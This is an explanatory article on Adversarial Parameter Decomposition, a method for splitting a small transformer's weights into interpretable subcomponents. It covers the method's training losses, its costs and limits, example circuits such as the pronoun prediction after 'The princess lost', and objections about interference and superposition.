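Removing components in many different combinations is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant ones together. Suppose component A adds 3 to a token's score, component B subtracts 3, and the rest of the network gives the token a score of 1. Removing both leaves the score at 1, so both would seem unnecessary under the easier test. But removing only A gives −2 and removing only B gives 4, so both components matter on this input.

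Random removal would expose this pair, since it rarely keeps equal shares of A and B. It is less good at exposing many small effects. Suppose 50 components each add 0.1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. If each of the 100 is scaled by its own random number between 0 and 1, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 that subtract would raise it by 5.

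In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which searches for such harmful combinations (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). The search uses gradient ascent, which changes the scaling numbers step by step in the direction that most increases the error. It can never scale a subcomponent below its predicted importance, so it cannot remove the parts that the decomposition marks as necessary. Any set of subcomponents that includes the necessary ones should therefore reproduce the original output. Drori's pruned circuits did not have to pass such a test, so they could depend on removals that happened to cancel.

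### The five training losses

For each matrix, VPD also keeps a remainder Δ, the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The masked matrix is:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

Each mask m lies between the subcomponent's importance and 1. The remainder always has an importance of zero, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

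- The *adversarial reconstruction loss* is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and masked models, with masks from the harmful search.
- The *stochastic reconstruction loss* is the same divergence with random masks.
- The *importance loss* adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents, for a chosen power p, so that few are important on each token.
- The *frequency loss* multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + S), where S is the sum of that subcomponent's gᵖ over the whole batch of text.
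- The *remainder loss* adds up the squared entries of Δ, to keep the remainder small.

The frequency loss discourages subcomponents that do several jobs. Suppose that two unrelated jobs each come up on 100 tokens in a batch, never on the same token, and that a subcomponent's importance is 1 whenever it is in use. The importance loss is 200 whether one subcomponent does both jobs or each job has its own. The frequency loss is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, for the shared subcomponent, but only 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,330, for the separate ones.

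Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this problem. Some subcomponents seemed to do one job when the input pointed strongly along v and an unrelated one when it pointed strongly the other way. The researchers are not confident that their choice for any of the losses is the best one.

### What the decomposition costs

VPD was applied to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile, a large text collection. The model has 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors. VPD used only about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available for these matrices. Processing a token takes 205 subcomponents on average, or 2.1% of those used.

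The table shows the model's loss when different parts stay switched on, always without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
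| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents nearly reproduce the original model. Keeping only those with any importance on each token raises the loss by 0.23, which means the model gives the correct token about a fifth less probability, on geometric average. That loss is no better than the original model's after about an eighth of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features. When it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the resulting model performed like GPT-4 after 10% of its training, though the two original models may not have been equally efficient to train.

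The gap is larger in the harmful search, which finds masks that give a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore strongly affect the output, so the decomposition falls well short of its own standard.

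VPD had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them. That advantage disappeared when the team trained and tested both methods on a range of matching objectives, although the transcoders did badly on objectives they had not been trained on. The team compared interpretability by asking a language model to pick out the one text that did not activate a unit. When the team ignored the weakest importances, the subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features.

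### Why the pieces do not multiply

VPD has a clearer advantage in the number of units it finds, which barely changes with the number available. Training it with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents left about 6,500 to 7,000 live each time (by a stricter definition of "live" than the one above). The number of live transcoder features grew roughly in line with the number available, which is the same splitting that scattered "during" over many features in Haiku.

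The difference comes from the masks. A decomposition with one component for each training text could reproduce the model's output on each text using only that component, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. It fails when the masks switch on components for other texts, because these also contribute to the output. Splitting a single mechanism into narrow components fails for the same reason.

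The same requirement is supposed to let explanations of single inputs combine into a global one. If one input needs components S₁ and another needs S₂, a model with both sets should still give roughly the right output on both inputs. In principle, researchers could then merge explanations of more and more inputs until they covered the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

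### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To trace this prediction, the team froze the subcomponents and learned new importances for it alone, again with random and adversarial masks. They drew the connections between the remaining subcomponents as an attribution graph. The strength of an edge is the target's gradient with respect to the source, multiplied by the source's activation and importance. They blocked gradients through other subcomponents, so each edge measures only a direct effect.

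The graph has 150 subcomponents, and the two largest positive contributions to "her" come from separate paths:

1. Subcomponents of the first MLP respond to "princess". Attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the word "lost", where it raises the score of "her".
2. Other subcomponents recognise "lost" as a verb. An MLP subcomponent in the third layer then raises the score of pronouns that could follow it.

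The query and key subcomponents on the first path are active on almost every token, so the model seems to attend to the previous word as it usually does, rather than search for a person. Removing the path's last attention subcomponent from the original model changed the top prediction to "his", which is good evidence that the model itself uses this path. Not every unit on the path has a single meaning, since one MLP subcomponent responds to female names and words about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps scientific ones.

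The team then repeated the pruning without random or adversarial masks, and only six subcomponents remained. They belong almost exactly to the same two paths, but the two graphs behave very differently:

| Subcomponents in the graph | Probability of "her" using only the graph | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph gives "her" a higher probability than the original model does, and it also works on "The lady lost". But it leaves out the subcomponents that suppress other continuations, and its prediction collapses when the masks switch on some of the subcomponents outside the graph. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits by learning masks.

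The larger graph is more faithful, but 150 subcomponents for a single word are hard to read, and the team explains only part of the graph. Predicting the closing bracket after "<u, v" took 158 subcomponents. OpenAI's string-closing circuit had 12 nodes, but it came from a model trained to have few nonzero weights and did not have to withstand adversarial masks.

Some of the structure carries over to similar prompts. For "The prince lost", the graph has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 at the same positions. The verb path is among them, but the path for femaleness is missing. When the team ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents of the small prince graph, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless the text contradicts them.

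### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent does what its description suggests, changing it should have a predictable effect. The team found one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its output vector with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without further training.

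Conventional fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples did better, with fewer side effects near the emoticons and elsewhere. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

### Fixed weights in attention

The princess graph describes one prompt, but VPD also yields some weights that are the same for every prompt. For one attention head, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent contribute this amount to the score between two tokens:

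(v_q · x) × (u_qᵀ R u_k) × (v_k · y)

Here x and y are the rescaled residual streams at the query and key tokens, u_q and u_k are the parts of the output vectors that belong to this head, and R is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The middle factor is a fixed weight for a given head and distance.

In the second layer, VPD found 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. A person could look through that many, but not the billions of pairs per head that Haiku's features would give. When the strength of every pair is plotted at different distances, one pair stands out at short distances. It helps several heads attend to the previous token. None of the query or key subcomponents belongs to a single head, which may explain why individual heads are often hard to interpret.

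Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is". It interacts strongly with a key subcomponent for the word "it", so the pair helps detect phrases like "it is". The pair makes some mistakes, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A second key subcomponent similarly helps detect "there is" and "here are", with some overlap.

These weights are closer to a readable global table than the query-key weights between Haiku's features are. Both cover only the attention scores, and the team still used text to work out what the subcomponents respond to and which sign their activations usually have.

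MLPs have no such table, because the original neurons lie between the subcomponents of the first matrix and those of the second, as they did between SAE features. Nobody could therefore compute the model's output from the attribution graph alone, so Bushnaq and colleagues describe their graphs as incomplete explanations. Their preliminary tests suggest that the interactions at the neurons are simpler than they might have been, but they consider this evidence far from definitive.

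### Interference between subcomponents

Subcomponents in different layers still communicate through the residual stream, so there are virtual weights between them too. In a side note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that these weights will contain the same kinds of interference as the weights between features.

Each of the roughly 10,000 live subcomponents reads from or writes to a stream with only 768 dimensions, and splitting the weights differently does not add dimensions to the stream.

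Bushnaq and colleagues accept that superposition causes more interactions than the computation requires. Their causal importances identify which subcomponents matter on a given input, and training with masks is meant to ensure that the rest have little effect on the output. This helps separate computation from noise on a single input, but it does not provide a global list of real connections, because a subcomponent that is unimportant on one input can be essential on another.

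They also argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A strong enough search could combine small amounts of interference from many unused circuits until the output changed, which could rule out a decomposition that most people would consider correct. They think these circuits are slightly involved in the output, but that this matters only when someone removes a very particular set of components on a very particular input. Leaving the circuits out makes the description much shorter and keeps it mostly faithful. They suggest requiring only enough robustness to cover the ablations and inputs that researchers care about.

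That is a reasonable standard for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it gives less assurance about adversarial examples, which alter the input rather than remove components. A decomposition could pass ablation tests on normal text and still omit interactions that an adversarial input would trigger.

### One weight, two features

A different objection is to the assumption that circuits add together. In an appendix to their note on interference, Olah and colleagues describe a network that must double each of two features, which have to share a single dimension. The network puts them in opposite directions, with feature A positive and feature B negative, so multiplying by 2 doubles both.

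A circuit that doubles A needs a weight of 2 on this dimension, and so does a circuit that doubles B. The network needs only a weight of 2 in total, because the circuits share it. Adding the two circuits' weights would give 4, which would quadruple both features. Olah and colleagues therefore suggest that weights in superposition may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. They name APD as a method that assumes the weights add up.

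VPD's frequency loss is a partial answer, since it encourages a subcomponent with two jobs to split. Splitting can work if each job uses a separate part of the weights, for example if the two jobs write to different places. It cannot work here. Suppose the weight of 2 is split into one part for A and another for B. When only A is present, B's part should be removable, so A's part must be 2. By the same reasoning, B's part must also be 2. But the two parts have to add up to 2, so VPD would have to keep a single subcomponent that is important for both features.

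One could accept that subcomponent as the real unit, because the network stores only one number, and still tell its two uses apart by the sign of the input. Olah and colleagues find this less natural when features overlap without being exact opposites. Such features share only part of their weights, and the shared weights differ in value. Their example is a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions.
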